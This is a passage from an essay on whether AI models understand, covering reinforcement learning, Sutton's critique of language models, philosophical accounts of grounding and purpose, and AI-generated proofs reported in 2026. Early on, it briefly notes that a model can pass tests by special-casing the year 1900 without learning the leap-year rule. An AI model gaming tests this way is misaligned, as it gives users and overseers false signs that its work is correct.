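Pretraining adjusts the model in the same way, but it uses text that people wrote and always makes that text more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text, and training makes that text more likely or not depending on the result. Nobody needs to have solved the problem, as long as somebody can say how to test a solution.

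But if all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and nothing changes. The model has to succeed sometimes with what it already knows, and it got most of that from human writing. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that, given enough tries, models without this training could solve at least as many problems as the trained versions. So training at that time seemed mostly to make good attempts more frequent. A model can also pass the tests without learning the rule. If 1900 is the only such year in the tests, a program that treats it as a special case will pass.

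### Learning from what happens

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human data can't take AI much further, because it doesn't contain what people have yet to discover. They want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards that depend on what happens in the world. For example, an expert who approves a cake recipe is guessing how the cake will turn out, while someone who eats it can report how it did. Most human feedback on models is like the expert's approval, so it can't reward a recipe for being better than the expert realises.

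Silver and Sutton also think that copying human reasoning would preserve its errors. A model trained to reason as people did 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have needed to test predictions to do better. Their main example of learning from feedback is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people. It then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

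Sutton is much less hopeful about language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they mimic people and don't work out what to do. He argued that they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns to predict what will happen and can be surprised when its prediction is wrong. He added that predicting text gives a model no goal in the world, so nothing makes one action better than another.

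This is a fair description of pretraining, but it doesn't fit the leap-year program, which failed because it didn't match the calendar, not because it differed from what a person would have written. Part of the objection still holds, because a released model's weights usually don't change when its programs crash.

Developers have partly worked around this. Van Duijn and colleagues use *harness* for the code that surrounds a model. This code calls tools, stores information and puts the results into later prompts. A harness could save a note about the year 1900, and the model could use that note months later. Sutton might call this looking things up, not learning. A functionalist who counts the notes as part of the system would say the system has learned from a mistake.

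### Is a computer something to encounter?

A model can encounter a computer, because the computer responds to what the model does. If the model's command deletes a file, the next command that needs the file will fail, whatever people have written about such commands. Models trained in this way have therefore had real causal encounters, but only with software, and they can't learn from those how a wet pan slips.

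Piaget's account gives some reason to expect that a model could learn mathematics by practicing with a proof checker, even if that practice could never teach it about a physical object like a pan. The model deals with a program and never with numbers themselves, but Piaget's friend with the ten pebbles didn't encounter numbers either. In Piaget's view, he learned from his own actions, and the pebbles only had to stay where he put them. A checker plays a similar role for a model by keeping track of what the model has established and rejecting any step that doesn't follow.

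A robot body would give an AI physical contact with objects such as a pan. But people often train robots by steering their arms remotely and having a network copy the movements, so a robot can have a body and still learn mainly by imitation. A coding agent has no body but learns from its own mistakes. Arguments about experience usually assume that having a body and learning from one's own mistakes go together, as they do in a child.

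People who believe thought requires a history should find the coding agent fairly impressive. Davidson required an artefact to have learned from causal interactions, and he thought language depends on two creatures responding to the same object and to each other. A programmer and a model working on the same error message come close to that, though it wouldn't show that the model means anything by "dog". On Dretske's account, a test can give the model's inner states a function, as berries did for the bird's. It may be unclear whether that function is to track leap years or to pass the tests, which is the same difficulty as with the magnetic bacteria. Varied tests that the model hasn't seen would help to show which it is.

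Bender and Koller allowed that records of interaction might provide some meaning, so they can accept all of this. For Harnad, the robot would matter much more than the checker, because the checker only returns more symbols. Neither would change Searle's mind, since the machine would still be running a program.

Other philosophers ask whether an AI agent acts for purposes of its own. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), Shea argues that AI agents currently act for purposes imposed from outside, while living things have their own. Shea doesn't think this depends on what an agent is made of, and sees tiny hints that AI systems could develop their own purposes. In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane likewise says the answer depends on whether the agents have their own goals.

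People evolved to feel hunger and did not choose it, so a goal can be someone's own even if it came from elsewhere. Perhaps the difference is that hunger benefits the animal that feels it, while repairing a program benefits the user. That would bring back the argument from stakes, and with it the problem of explaining what having a stake adds to a grasp of tax law. An agent could lack purposes of its own and still understand why the program failed for the year 1900. If Cochrane is right that having a mind requires purposes of one's own, we would still have to decide whether this kind of understanding requires a mind.

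### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers by its models, covering 372 open problems in mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) called that day one of the biggest in mathematical history.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. Its models fully solved 63% of 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, came with 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

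One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for a wide range of optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Proofs in this area often depend on a *code*, a way of spreading information so that checking a few places will reveal most errors. Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years. She wrote that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", rather than using either of the two that specialists would have expected, and called it "alien craziness".

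The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was settled in November. It concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. If each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, one would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. Roughly, if the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a million is 1,000.

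On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then they had confirmed that the code states the right theorem, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

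Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and found the right situation in which to try them. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". An older proof of a related theorem had relied on *multiplicity*, which is when a function reaches zero several times over at a single point. Anything similar is hard to find for whole numbers, so the new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed a chain of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X, a single line that Alpöge thought would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". A sum up to a million, for example, would need a chain of a thousand lifts.

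Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP≠VNP, a conjecture about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a certain formula. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs give different lower bounds on that number. This makes it unlikely that the models copied the same unpublished argument. Copying is a concern because models train on so much text. Before OpenAI announced its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, mathematicians were already passing around rumours about where the proof came from. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

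### Recombining what people already knew

Nobody had produced these proofs before, so they refute the claim that models can only reproduce what people have already made. A sceptic can still say, with some truth, that the models only recombined known ideas. The October release also included a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that the November proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

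But mathematicians recombine ideas too. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that solving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A person who found such a connection would have been credited with a great achievement. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, jokes that AI is "merely combining known ideas and writing up the proofs badly", implying that most mathematicians do the same.

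So the sceptic needs a narrower claim, such as the one in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" that models stitch words together by likelihood without reference to meaning. Perhaps a model produces attempts this way and a checker discards the ones that fail, much as evolution produced eyes without understanding optics.

A system that guessed at random and relied on a checker would be very unlikely to find a long proof. If a proof takes 40 steps, with ten valid moves at each step and only one that leads toward the theorem, there are 10⁴⁰ possible paths. A checker doesn't narrow these down, because it checks whether a move is valid, not whether it is useful. To succeed once in a thousand tries, a system would have to choose the useful move about 84% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Real theorems usually have more than one proof, but they also offer far more than ten valid moves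 at each step. A system that finds a proof in three hours must have a good way to pick out promising moves.

It might do this by remembering similar proofs. That reasonably explains many of the 372 results, but it is a poor explanation for a code unlike anything a specialist had seen. Alternatively, the model might represent how the parts of the problem fit together. On a model-based account, that would be understanding, but nobody can confirm that models do this without examining what happens inside them as they work.

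The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, gives much of the credit to people. He points out that Alpöge guided Claude for months, and thinks current AI could not have succeeded alone. He may be right about that proof. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Claude failed when an Anthropic employee asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis in August, though it improved a longstanding partial result. But most of the October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarises, so guidance can't explain those.

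Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by brute force, examining up to 200 million positions a second. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, which is too few for much brute-force search.

### Can the models explain their proofs?

Someone can prove a theorem without fully understanding why it is true. In the ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) predicts that mathematicians will be satisfied only once they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves. By that standard, the models' papers were poor. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it relied on earlier work without discussing results that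 seemed to rule out using it. Alpöge released no readable paper. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that the written version of the proof runs to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary.

Bad writing is weak evidence against understanding, since mathematicians also write badly about proofs they understand. The writing could also be partly fixed. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra for a clear statement of what one part of the proof achieved, it assembled one from claims scattered through the paper. Gasarch reports that his co-blogger, Lance Fortnow, asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. A more demanding test would be to change an assumption and ask where the proof fails, or to ask for a simpler proof. Moshkovitz suspects there may be a proof that uses a more natural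 code. A model that found it and could explain why the strange code was unnecessary would show much of what mathematicians mean by understanding.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

Mathematics may be the subject in which contact with physical things matters least. Chalmers's pure thinker, which has never sensed anything, could still prove that there are infinitely many primes, because the definition of a prime fully specifies what a prime is. Written descriptions of stoves omit most of what there is to know about them. So someone who thinks that understanding heat requires encountering hot things can accept all these proofs without changing her mind.

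Marcus explains the models' success in mathematics differently. Claude could use Lean, a program that checks proofs, along with a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people had written in it. Medicine and business have nothing comparable; no program can certify that a diagnosis is right, for example. Williams similarly suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

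These two explanations have opposite implications for the route claim. If mathematics needs no encounter, the models' success shows that the claim doesn't hold there. But if they succeeded because checkers could respond to millions of their attempts, mathematics is the field in which they have had the most practice with feedback, and the route claim becomes more plausible. We should then expect models to do worse wherever such feedback is rare. The proofs don't show which explanation is right. It would help to train two copies of a model on the same mathematical writing, let only one of them practise with a checker, and compare how they do on new problems.

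### Judgement without a checker

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that models' judgement is nothing like people's. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, he compares a model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never met a body. He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models often reached similar conclusions to people, but people referred to outside facts, earlier events and their own experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. In tests with moral dilemmas, the models reproduced human reasoning about "what if" cases fairly well, and Quattrociocchi attributes this to patterns in text too.

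The difference in reasons is interesting, but Quattrociocchi's conclusions go much further. He says that a model can't form beliefs, revise them or check what it says against the world, but an agent with a search engine can look up whether a headline is true. A coding agent checks its work every time it runs a program. He doesn't name the six models in his essay or report any scores, so a reader can't tell how close their ratings were to people's or whether the leading models of 2026 would do the same. The reasons that models and people give are also an unreliable guide to how they reached a judgement. And when models handle "what if" questions well, their training on text isn't enough to show that they aren't reasoning.

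A more recent failure of judgement involves the Riemann hypothesis. Someone asked Claude how likely an attempt to prove it was to succeed within a 40-day window. Mowshowitz reports that Claude answered 0.05% and said that anything above 0.5% would be "badly miscalibrated". People underestimated AI too, though Claude was remarkably confident. Tao had recently suggested 2050 for a proof with AI's help, and expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that any other problem on the Clay Institute's million-dollar list would be solved by the end of the year.

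Claude's biggest error, which it recognised afterwards, was failing to treat the question itself as evidence. People seldom ask for the odds of such a specific event without a reason, and one possible reason was that it had already happened. The young children in Piaget's conservation experiments may have made the opposite mistake of reading too much into an adult's repeated question. They had spent years with people who wanted things from them. A proof checker has no motives, so practice with one doesn't teach a model to consider why someone is asking.
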